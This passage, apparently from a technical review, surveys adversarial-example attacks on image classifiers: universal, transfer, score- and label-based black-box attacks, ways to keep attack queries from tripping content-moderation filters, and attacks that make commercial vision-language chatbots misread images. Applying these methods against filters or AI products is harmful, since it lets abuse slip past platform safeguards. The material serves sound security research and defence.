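Su and colleagues argue that their result weakens the explanation that many tiny changes add up, since changing one pixel was enough. But the change to that pixel was large. On the altered CIFAR-10 images, each of its colour values moved by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255, which gives an L2 size of at least 0.8. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which could spread its change over the whole image, needed an average L2 size of 0.17 on a CIFAR-10 network.

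### One pattern for most images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes the label of most images while staying within a budget. They built it up from DeepFool steps:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label changes, go on to another image.
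3. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes this image across the boundary, and add that to v.
4. Project v back onto the budget, as PGD does.
5. Go through the images again until v fools the desired share of them.

They built the pattern from 10,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity budget of 10/255, then added it to 50,000 other photographs. The pattern changed the label of 93.7% of them on VGG-F, 84.0% on ResNet-152, 78.9% on GoogLeNet and 77.8% on VGG-19. These rates count every change of label, even on photographs the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite the same as success rates for other attacks.

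A pattern built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled GoogLeNet more than 30% of the time. Patterns built for one network also fooled others, at rates between 39% and 74%. Most of the fooled images were given one of a few "dominant" labels.

An effective universal pattern changed about 85% of labels on CaffeNet, while a random pattern of the same L2 size changed only 10%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the boundaries near different images face in similar directions, so the same change can move many images across them. To check this, they collected the shortest route to the boundary for many images and found the 100 directions that these routes had most in common. A random mixture of those directions fooled the model on 38% of new images. This supports their explanation, but the gap between 38% and 85% shows that the choice of direction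 within that group also matters a lot.

Training on universal patterns helped only a little. After five more passes through the data with a pool of ten patterns, a newly computed pattern fooled VGG-F 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%, but a second round raised the rate to 80.0%. Xu and Singh (2022) point out in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that earlier methods did not make patterns that survive changes such as rotation or altered contrast, which makes them harder for an attacker to use in practice. Their own patterns were up to 23% more robust.

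### Faster searches for the minimum

The Carlini–Wagner attack is accurate but slow, because it solves the problem again for every value of c. Later attacks drop c and adjust the size of the perturbation as they go. In Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which Rony and colleagues published in 2018, each step follows the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a set L2 length. If the current image fools the model, the next perturbation is 5% shorter; otherwise, it is 5% longer. Suppose the boundary lies 0.88 away in the direction of the attack. The first four lengths are then 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. The last is too short to fool the model, so the next length is 0.90 again. The attack returns the smallest perturbation that worked. DDN found perturbations about as small as Carlini and Wagner's in as few as 100 steps.

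The Fast Minimum-Norm attack of Pintor and colleagues (2021) extends this approach to the L0, L1 and L-infinity norms. Until the attack first fools the model, it sets the size of the change using DeepFool's linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

For L0, Cinà and colleagues developed σ-zero in 2024. Counting the changed values gives no slope to follow, so σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth sum:

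δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a value that changes by 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, while one that changes by 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack lowers this sum together with the logit margin and resets the smallest changes to zero at each step. It needs neither JSMA's search over pairs nor Carlini and Wagner's repeated L2 attacks. The *AttackBench* comparison ranks these newer attacks among the strongest.

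## Images that also fool models they were not made for

Most of the attacks described so far need the target model's gradients, and a company that runs a classifier on its own servers doesn't release those. An attacker can often do without them, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, as Szegedy and colleagues found with MNIST networks in 2013. A transfer attack has three steps:

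1. Get a surrogate model, either by downloading a public network for a similar task or by training one.
2. Make an adversarial image against the surrogate with a white-box attack such as FGSM or PGD.
3. Send the image to the target model.

It is hard to predict whether an adversarial example made for one model will fool another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

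### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only the target's top label and has no large set of training images. Their surrogate learns from labels that the target supplies:

1. Collect a few typical images, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them.
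3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Make a new image from each existing one by adding λ × sign(s). Here s lists the slopes of the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave, and λ is 0.1.
5. Repeat from the second instruction with the enlarged set.

The fourth instruction moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the surrogate's output, so the new labels help locate the target's boundaries. Images of random noise didn't work, because the surrogate learned nothing from their labels. The set doubles each round, so 100 starting images lead to 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

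Papernot and colleagues first attacked MetaMind, an online service that trained networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and got access to a network that was 94.97% accurate, with no information about its design. A surrogate that started from 150 other MNIST digits was only 81.20% accurate, yet FGSM images made for it, with ε = 0.3, fooled MetaMind's network 84.24% of the time. Another surrogate started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was 67.00% accurate, and its images fooled the network 78.72% of the time. Evidently, a surrogate can be a poor classifier as long as its decision boundaries are roughly where the target network's are.

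The same attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google used 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate. Amazon's model mislabelled 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which made it an easy target. The ε of 0.3 was also a large change, and all three companies had trained their models automatically on digits that the researchers uploaded. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes this Google service from Cloud Vision, a ready-made product that Google trained on its own data. The 2016 results are therefore weak evidence of how well such products resist a transfer attack.

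The target doesn't have to be a neural network. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used the method to imitate support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A decision tree has no gradient to follow because its output jumps from one label to another, but an attacker can use the surrogate's gradient instead.

An attack can work better with a surrogate's gradient than with the target's own. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with an ε of 0.15 and then attacked it with an ε of 0.3. FGSM fooled the network 10.12% of the time using the network's own gradient and 38.54% of the time using a surrogate's. The surrogate had not been trained on adversarial examples, so its gradient was still useful for finding images that fooled the target.

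### Several surrogates at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved from digits to photographs in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted examples made for one network fooled a second network 61% to 95% of the time. The changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, compared with 1.7 in the 2013 attack on AlexNet. Changes smaller than 2 on that scale fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly.

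Targeted attacks almost never transferred, with the second network giving the attacker's chosen label to between 0% and 4% of the images. To see why, Liu and colleagues changed one photograph along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and mapped the labels that five networks gave to the results. The region with the correct label had similar edges for all five networks, so a change that crossed the edge for one network usually crossed it for the others, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Farther out, the networks gave different wrong labels, so a change that produced the attacker's chosen label on one network rarely produced it on another.

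The map also helps explain why one-step attacks rarely reach a chosen label even on the network they were made for. No network gave more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels across the whole map, so a step along a single line will probably miss the label the attacker wants. The map covers a single photograph, but the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other for most of the images.

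Their remedy was to attack several surrogates together. If pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label t, the attack solves this problem:

minimise −log(α₁p₁ + … + αₖpₖ)

The weights α add up to 1. If three equally weighted surrogates assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 to t, the average is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one network can raise only one term in the average, so the attack favours changes that work on several networks.

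Liu and colleagues attacked four of their five networks at a time and tested the images on the fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen label to 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network they had left out. Untargeted attacks on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with smaller changes to the images than the attacks on a single network had used.

They also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the images made with VGG-16 alone, 57% got labels unrelated to the photograph, and 2% got labels close to the target. For images made with four surrogates, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye whether a label was related and tested only 100 images of each kind.

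### Why ten steps can transfer worse than one

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than 100 attacks under common conditions. Most of the attacks used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They tried each attack on 13 models: the ResNet-50 itself, seven other undefended networks and five defences.

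FGSM fooled the surrogate ResNet-50 49.2% of the time, while iterated FGSM, another name for the basic iterative method, fooled it 99.6% of the time. On the other 12 models, FGSM did better, with an average of 28.7% compared with 21.7% for iterated FGSM. Including the surrogate, the averages are 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for iterated FGSM.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, as when a network memorises details of its training images. The iterated attack recalculates the gradient at each step, so it can follow fine details of the surrogate's loss to a narrow peak that other networks don't share. Suppose one altered image has a surrogate loss of 9 that drops to 1 if its pixel values change slightly, and another has a loss of 6 that stays above 5 under any similarly small change. If another network's loss resembles the surrogate's but has its peaks in slightly different places,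 the second image is more likely to fool it.

Studies before this test had already found that iterated attacks transfer worse than single-step ones. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites these findings, along with a reply that iterated attacks can transfer well if the gradient is guided properly. Most later methods try to provide that guidance.

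### Six families of remedies

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks into six families. Gradient-based attacks change how the steps use the gradient. The best known adds momentum, a running total m of past gradients:

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(mₜ₊₁))

Dividing the gradient gₜ by its L1 norm, the sum of its entries' absolute values, gives every step equal weight, and μ sets how much of the running total carries over to the next step. If μ is 1 and one pixel's entries in three successive scaled gradients are 0.003, 0.002 and −0.001, the running total is 0.003, then 0.005, then 0.004. The pixel value therefore rises at all three steps, whereas iterated FGSM would lower it at the third. Momentum reduces the effect of brief reversals, which are more likely to reflect details of the surrogate. The Gradient Relevance Attack (GRA) also averages gradients from several points around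 the current image and penalises changes of sign between steps.

Input-transformation attacks alter the image before computing each gradient. The Diverse Inputs Method randomly resizes the image, then pads it to a fixed size. The perturbation then has to work at many sizes and positions, so it can't rely on exactly how the surrogate responds to one arrangement of pixels. Later attacks shuffle and rotate blocks of the image or mix in other pictures.

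A third family of attacks replaces the cross-entropy loss. Many of them target activity in the surrogate's middle layers, which is more likely to be shared across networks than the final outputs are. One method masks random parts of the image, averages the resulting gradients to find which features matter for the correct label, and suppresses those features.

Generation-based attacks train a second network to produce perturbations. Training takes time, but the finished generator needs only one pass per image.

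Model-related attacks modify the surrogate itself. In ResNets, the Skip Gradient Method gives more weight to the gradient that flows back through skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Other methods retrain the surrogate so that its gradients transfer better.

The sixth family consists of ensembles like those of Liu and colleagues. Some average the networks' logits or losses instead of their probabilities. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so some methods create variants of one network by randomly switching off units.

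### What the common test found

The table gives success rates for five gradient-based attacks on the ResNet-50 surrogate and three other networks, with the average over all 13 models. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 30.3% |
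| Iterated FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 67.9% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 77.5% |

MEF, the strongest of the gradient-based attacks, looks for images around which the loss stays high in every direction. Its success fits the overfitting explanation, and so does GRA's result. GRA fools its own surrogate slightly less often than iterated FGSM does, but it fools the ViT six times as often.

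The best average in the whole test was 91.2%, for OPS, an input-transformation attack that also randomly varies the surrogate. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing families directly, because attackers can combine them and most of the attacks outside the first family already include momentum.

The success rates count every wrong label, including mistakes the model would make on the unaltered photograph. This probably explains why three attacks have similar success rates against one adversarially trained network (40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for iterated FGSM and 40.6% for iterated FGSM with momentum). Most of that network's errors may be unrelated to the attacks.

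Averaging four convolutional surrogates instead of using the ResNet-50 alone raised the momentum attack's mean success on the nine models outside that group from 27.7% to 52.2%. Targeted attacks remained much harder. With plain averaging of surrogates, each of the four vision transformers in the test gave the chosen label to less than 1% of the images. The best targeted method, which learns a new combination of image transformations at each step, averaged 56.6% success.

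Many published methods did not improve on older ones. An attack called VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, averaged 52.7%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it in the review scored lower, and three of those ten also scored below plain momentum. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons. Some researchers had left out strong competitors, and some had compared input-transformation attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are generally weaker. They also found that several studies tested images as unrounded numbers, and advise saving the images as ordinary files before testing.

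### Surrogates that share the target's training data

The ResNet-50 and most of its targets in that test had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet labels. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that an outsider wouldn't normally have the target's training data or know its labels. In 16 of the 18 attack studies they list, the surrogate and target had overlapping training data, and in all 18 their labels overlapped.

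To measure the effect, they collected about two million images from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates on small subsets of classes. They then trained generators to fool these surrogates and used the perturbations against ordinary ImageNet networks. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, for three groups of surrogates.

| Surrogates | Separate data, 24 classes | Shared ImageNet data, 1,000 classes |
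|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The criticism is fair, because shared data made the attacks look 4 to 14 points stronger, but most of the effect remained without shared data. The comparison also overstates the role of the data, because the surrogates in the last column were trained on many more classes. With separate data, the first group caused a drop of only 33.6 points when its surrogates were trained on two classes.

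Transfer weakens further when the target has a very different task. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trained a perturbation generator against four ImageNet networks, with a budget of 10/255, and tested it on classifiers for other datasets. The attack reduced a bird-species classifier's accuracy to 29%, but a house-number classifier was still 86% accurate.

### Moving an image's embedding

Chatbots that describe pictures have no fixed list of labels, so an attack on them can't simply raise one label's probability. Attackers instead use surrogates such as CLIP, a family of models that match images with text by converting each image or caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together, so an image's embedding reflects what the image shows.

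The attacker picks a second picture that shows what the chatbot should "see", and changes the first until the surrogate f gives the two similar embeddings:

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(x_target)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, it is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The attack needs no label or caption and can take the same signed gradient steps as iterated FGSM.

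Early versions often failed on commercial chatbots. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined failed attempts and found that the perturbations resembled evenly spread noise with little recognisable detail. About 20% of the chatbots' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

Their own method, M-Attack, takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image at every step and enlarges it to full size. It then moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target picture, or of a crop from the target, averaging over three surrogate CLIP models. Each part of the image therefore has to carry some of the target's content. Matching whole images instead led to overfitting again, with the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success on the chatbots.

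Li and colleagues report success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. An earlier attack had reached 22% on Google's Bard. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) points out that a random crop of the target picture can leave out the object that matters. Its version adds other pictures whose embeddings are close to the target's and crops the target less drastically.

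### Commercial models in 2025 and 2026

Newer commercial models resist these attacks better, at least in tests that run the same attack on several generations. *DarkLLM* (2026) repeated M-Attack with a single surrogate and counted how often the model's caption described the target. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used the SimVLA attack to alter both pictures and their captions, then asked small models whether the two matched.

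| Attack | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | GPT-4.1: 66% | GPT-5 mini: 34% |
| M-Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 53% | Gemini 3 Flash: 42% |
| SimVLA | GPT-4.1 mini: 72% | GPT-5 mini: 50% |
| SimVLA | GPT-4.1 nano: 73% | GPT-5 nano: 35% |

The first row compares a full-sized model with a small one, but the other three compare models of the same class. The two attacks' rates aren't comparable, because making a model produce a chosen description is harder than making it misjudge whether a picture and caption match.

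Attacks have improved too. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tries to remove the part of the gradient that is specific to the surrogate model. This raised the success rate of captioning attacks by 15 percentage points on Claude 3.5, to 67.71%, and by about 9 points on GPT-4o, to 67.46%.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses a chatbot's answers to decide where to change the picture. The method hides random patches, has an open model describe what is left, and finds which hidden patches change the description most. It then allows the full perturbation budget in those areas and less elsewhere, and computes the perturbation on a group of surrogate models. In tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 93% of attacks succeeded without any earlier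 query to the target. When the method probed the target itself instead of an open model, the highest success rate was 97%.

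## Attacks that see only the model's answers

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. An attacker who can send images to the target can use its answers instead. Probabilities are much more useful for this than the top label alone, because they usually shift a little whenever the image changes, while the top label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary.

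### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the input gradient from the target's probabilities. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its slopes. To find the slope for one value in the image, the attack raises the value slightly, then lowers it by the same amount, and compares the losses:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

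Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else, and h is 0.0001. If the loss is 2.00003 after the rise and 1.99997 after the fall, the slope is 0.00006/0.0002 = 0.3. The loss f is Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, computed from the logarithms of the probabilities, which is possible because the difference between two labels' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

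Each slope takes two queries, so one gradient for a 224 by 224 colour photograph takes 2 × 150,528 = 301,056 queries. Ten steps of PGD would take about three million.

At each step, ZOO picks 128 values, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and changes only those values, rather than computing a full gradient. For photographs, it also searches for a low-resolution perturbation, 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to cover the image. This leaves 3,072 values to search, so even a full gradient would take only 6,144 queries.

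The untargeted attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. It used at most 384,000 queries per photograph, fewer than the 536,406 needed to estimate one full gradient for the network's 299-by-299-pixel input. The average L2 change was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Chen and colleagues report only one targeted attack on this network, which made it classify a bagel as a "grand piano" after about 3.9 million queries.

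An h of 0.0001 is also too small for a service that accepts only ordinary 8-bit image files. It is about a fortieth of one step in pixel value, so the service would receive the same picture both times and the estimated slope would be zero.

### Random directions

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) changed all the values at once. They drew random directions u₁ to uₖ, moved the image a small distance σ forwards and backwards along each, and recorded P, the probability of the target label:

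g ≈ (1/2kσ) × the sum over j of [P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ

Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, and the sum gives more weight to directions with steeper slopes. Each estimate used 50 queries, or 25 pairs. The attack then took a PGD step using the sign of each component of the estimate.

An estimate made from 25 directions captures only about √(25/268,203), or 1%, of the length of a gradient with 268,203 entries. But it still tends to point uphill, and an attacker can make more than 10,000 such estimates with the queries needed to estimate the gradient one entry at a time.

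With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, about 13/255, the attack made Inception v3 give a randomly chosen label to 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, using a median of 11,550 queries. When the network returned only its top label and that label's probability, the researchers started from a picture of the target class and gradually moved it towards the original. This succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same approach to make Google Cloud Vision label one photograph of skiers "dog", with a budget of 0.1, twice as large as in the Inception v3 tests.

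### Random squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped gradient estimates altogether. The L-infinity version of their attack works by trial and error:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour in each stripe raised or lowered by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
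3. Query the model, and keep the new square only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the next label.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model gives a wrong label.

Each attempt uses one query. In a 224 by 224 photograph, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Throughout the attack, nearly every pixel value differs from the original by the full ε, so the attack never uses queries to test smaller changes.

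Squares suit attacks on convolutional networks because the networks' filters cover small square areas. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains the largest number of complete filter positions. On a ResNet-50, an attack that changed the colour uniformly within each square needed 73 queries on average, while one that changed the same number of scattered pixels independently needed 401.

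The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 10,000 queries each. The query counts cover successful attacks only.

| Network | Budget | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | L-infinity 0.05 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity 0.05 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | L-infinity 0.05 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
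| Inception v3 | L2 of 5 | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 of 5 | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |
| VGG-16 | L2 of 5 | 0.8% | 377 | 109 |

A median of 1 means that the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the photographs. These figures aren't comparable with the 11,550 queries above, which came from attacks that had to reach a chosen label. Bandits, a later untargeted method by Ilyas and colleagues, averaged 957 queries on Inception v3 under the same L-infinity budget, about five times as many as Square Attack.

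Square Attack also finds adversarial examples for networks whose gradients mislead PGD, which is why Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network against L-infinity changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with L2 changes of up to 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left the network's accuracy at 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

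### Walking along the boundary

Most small changes to an image don't change the label the model gives it, so an attacker who sees only labels can't detect their effect. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a study of a defence, reports that the best attacks that see scores need dozens of queries, while those that see only labels need thousands.

Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute for the missing score by sending the model 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and counting how many got the target label. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 photographs, but it took a median of 2.7 million queries.

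Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, started from an image that the model already mislabels and made it look more and more like the original. For an untargeted attack, their Boundary Attack begins with random noise. For a targeted one, it begins with a picture of the target class. It then repeats two moves:

1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
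2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original, and keep the result if the label is still wrong after that.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Close up, a boundary looks almost flat, so about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them.

On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack made 1.2 million queries per image on average, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack used only the model's labels, yet its images ended up closer to the originals, with a median squared change per value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner. The Boundary Attack's figure corresponds to a typical change of 0.0003, less than a tenth of a step in an 8-bit image, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would erase most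 of it. An attacker who only needs a change that people won't notice can stop after far fewer queries.

Defensive distillation hardly affected Brendel and colleagues' attack on MNIST, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the top label. The researchers also fooled two Clarifai services that recognise brands and celebrities. The changes to these images were mostly much larger, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

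### Estimating which way the boundary faces

The Boundary Attack learns little from a failed step, because it discards the step and tries again. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used failures as well as successes. At a point on the boundary, their attack tries B small random steps, u₁ to u_B. It records φ = 1 if the label is wrong after a step and φ = −1 if it is correct, and averages:

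direction ≈ (φ₁u₁ + … + φ_B u_B) / B

Suppose an image has two values, and the step (0.6, 0.8) gives a wrong label while the step (0.8, −0.6) gives the correct one. Reversing the second step and averaging it with the first gives (−0.1, 0.7), so raising the second value looks like the best way to move deeper into the wrong label's region.

Each round of HopSkipJump begins with a binary search between the original and the current misclassified image, which finds the boundary by halving the gap with each query. The attack then estimates the direction to move from there, using 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones. It jumps in that direction, halving the jump until the model misclassifies the result. The next binary search starts from that image and usually reaches the boundary at a point closer to the original.

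The table shows the median L2 distance from the original after a given number of queries. Both networks are ResNets.

| Images and goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
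| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For comparison, changing every value of a 224 by 224 photograph by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 12.2. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump fooled the network on about 70% of images after 1,000 queries, without changing any value by more than 8/255. The Boundary Attack took 20,000 queries to do as well.

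### Money and time

In 2018 Clarifai's detector of sexual images was free for the first 2,500 queries and then cost at least $2.40 per 1,000. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face service limits paying customers to 10 requests per second by default. The table applies that price and limit to the attacks above, ignoring the free queries. The attacks differ in goal and budget, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

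| Attack | Queries | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain finite-difference gradient | 301,056 | $723 | 8 hours |
| ZOO, untargeted | 384,000 | $922 | 11 hours |
| Random directions, targeted | 11,550 | $28 | 19 minutes |
| Square Attack on ResNet-50, untargeted | 11 | 3 cents | 1 second |
| Noisy copies, labels only, targeted | 2,700,000 | $6,480 | 3 days |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 1,200,000 | $2,880 | 33 hours |

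### Queries that raise an alarm

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure for a system that screens out bad content. A social network hardly notices another holiday photograph, but it may suspend an account that keeps uploading images its filter flags as pornographic. They therefore count two costs:

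cost = all queries × base cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged

On ImageNet, a query counted as flagged if the network still gave the original label. HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to reach a median L2 distance of 10, and 54% of them were flagged. The Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries to reach the same distance, and 84% were flagged. RayS, which flips the sign of the change across rectangular areas, reached an L-infinity distance of 8/255 with 328 queries, 74% of them flagged.

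A high share of flagged queries is hard to avoid, because about half of all random steps from a flat boundary land on the flagged side. Binary search also gets about half its queries flagged, but Debenedetti and colleagues found a way to reduce that share. To locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the original and misclassified images, binary search takes about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. An attacker who starts at the misclassified image and moves towards the original in tiny steps may need 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. Taking coarse steps and then fine ones needs at most about 63 queries, two of them flagged.

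They tested this on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures and aiming for a noticeable median change of 32/255. Ordinary RayS made 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the stealthier version made 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, as Meta does, the attacker would need about 12 accounts with the stealthier version instead of 25. The tradeoff was much worse for L2 attacks. On ImageNet, the stealthiest version of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a third but made over 1,000 times as many unflagged ones.

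Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries use up accounts too. X allows 2,400 posts a day per account, and they assume that it suspends an account after ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged and a million unflagged queries would then use up 10 accounts through violations and about 400 through the daily limit. Their own search chooses which point to test based on how much more a flagged query counts than an unflagged one. If it counts nine times as much, the search tests a point a tenth of the way from the misclassified image instead of halfway. Together with a similar change to how the attack estimates directions, this improved on earlier methods by up to 40% in some settings.

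Even so, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. Attacks that use scores usually start from the original image, so nearly all their queries are flagged until the attack succeeds. Square Attack would typically make only about ten flagged queries against an undefended ResNet-50, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security filter would reveal its scores.

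### Fewer queries, with help from surrogates

Recent label-only attacks use fewer queries to compare directions. Measuring the distance to the boundary along two directions takes two binary searches. *ADBA* (2024) instead tests both directions at one well-chosen distance. If only one fools the model there, that direction is better, and the comparison has taken two queries.

The most effective approach against chatbots in 2026 combines a few queries with surrogates. With 61 queries per picture to the target chatbot, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded on 90% of pictures with GPT-5, 79% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 59% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. AttackVLM, an older method that also queries the chatbot while building its perturbation, never exceeded 2%, even with 241 queries.

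The 121 queries cost about 15 cents per picture on GPT-5 and 21 cents on each of the other two models. At those prices, the 11,550 queries of the random-direction attack would cost $15 to $20. But most of the success comes from the surrogates, since the method does nearly as well when it probes an open model, where queries are free.

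## Printed images, stickers and objects

In all the attacks described so far, the attacker sends an image file to the model. A car or a security camera takes its own pictures, so the attacker can only change what is in front of the lens. The printer and the camera also alter what the attacker designed.

### What a camera does to a perturbation

A perturbation that changes each pixel value by a few steps works only if the altered values reach the network almost unchanged. When Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned perturbations in 2016, the average colour error was 22.9 on the 0-to-255 scale. They had needed to change a face by an average of only 1.7 to fool a face-recognition network with a digital file.

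Distance and angle weaken an attack in a different way. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8. From twice as far away, both may fall on a single sensor pixel, where the changes cancel out. A tilted camera stretches the pattern, so the changes land on the wrong pixels. Brighter light matters less because it shifts neighbouring pixels together.

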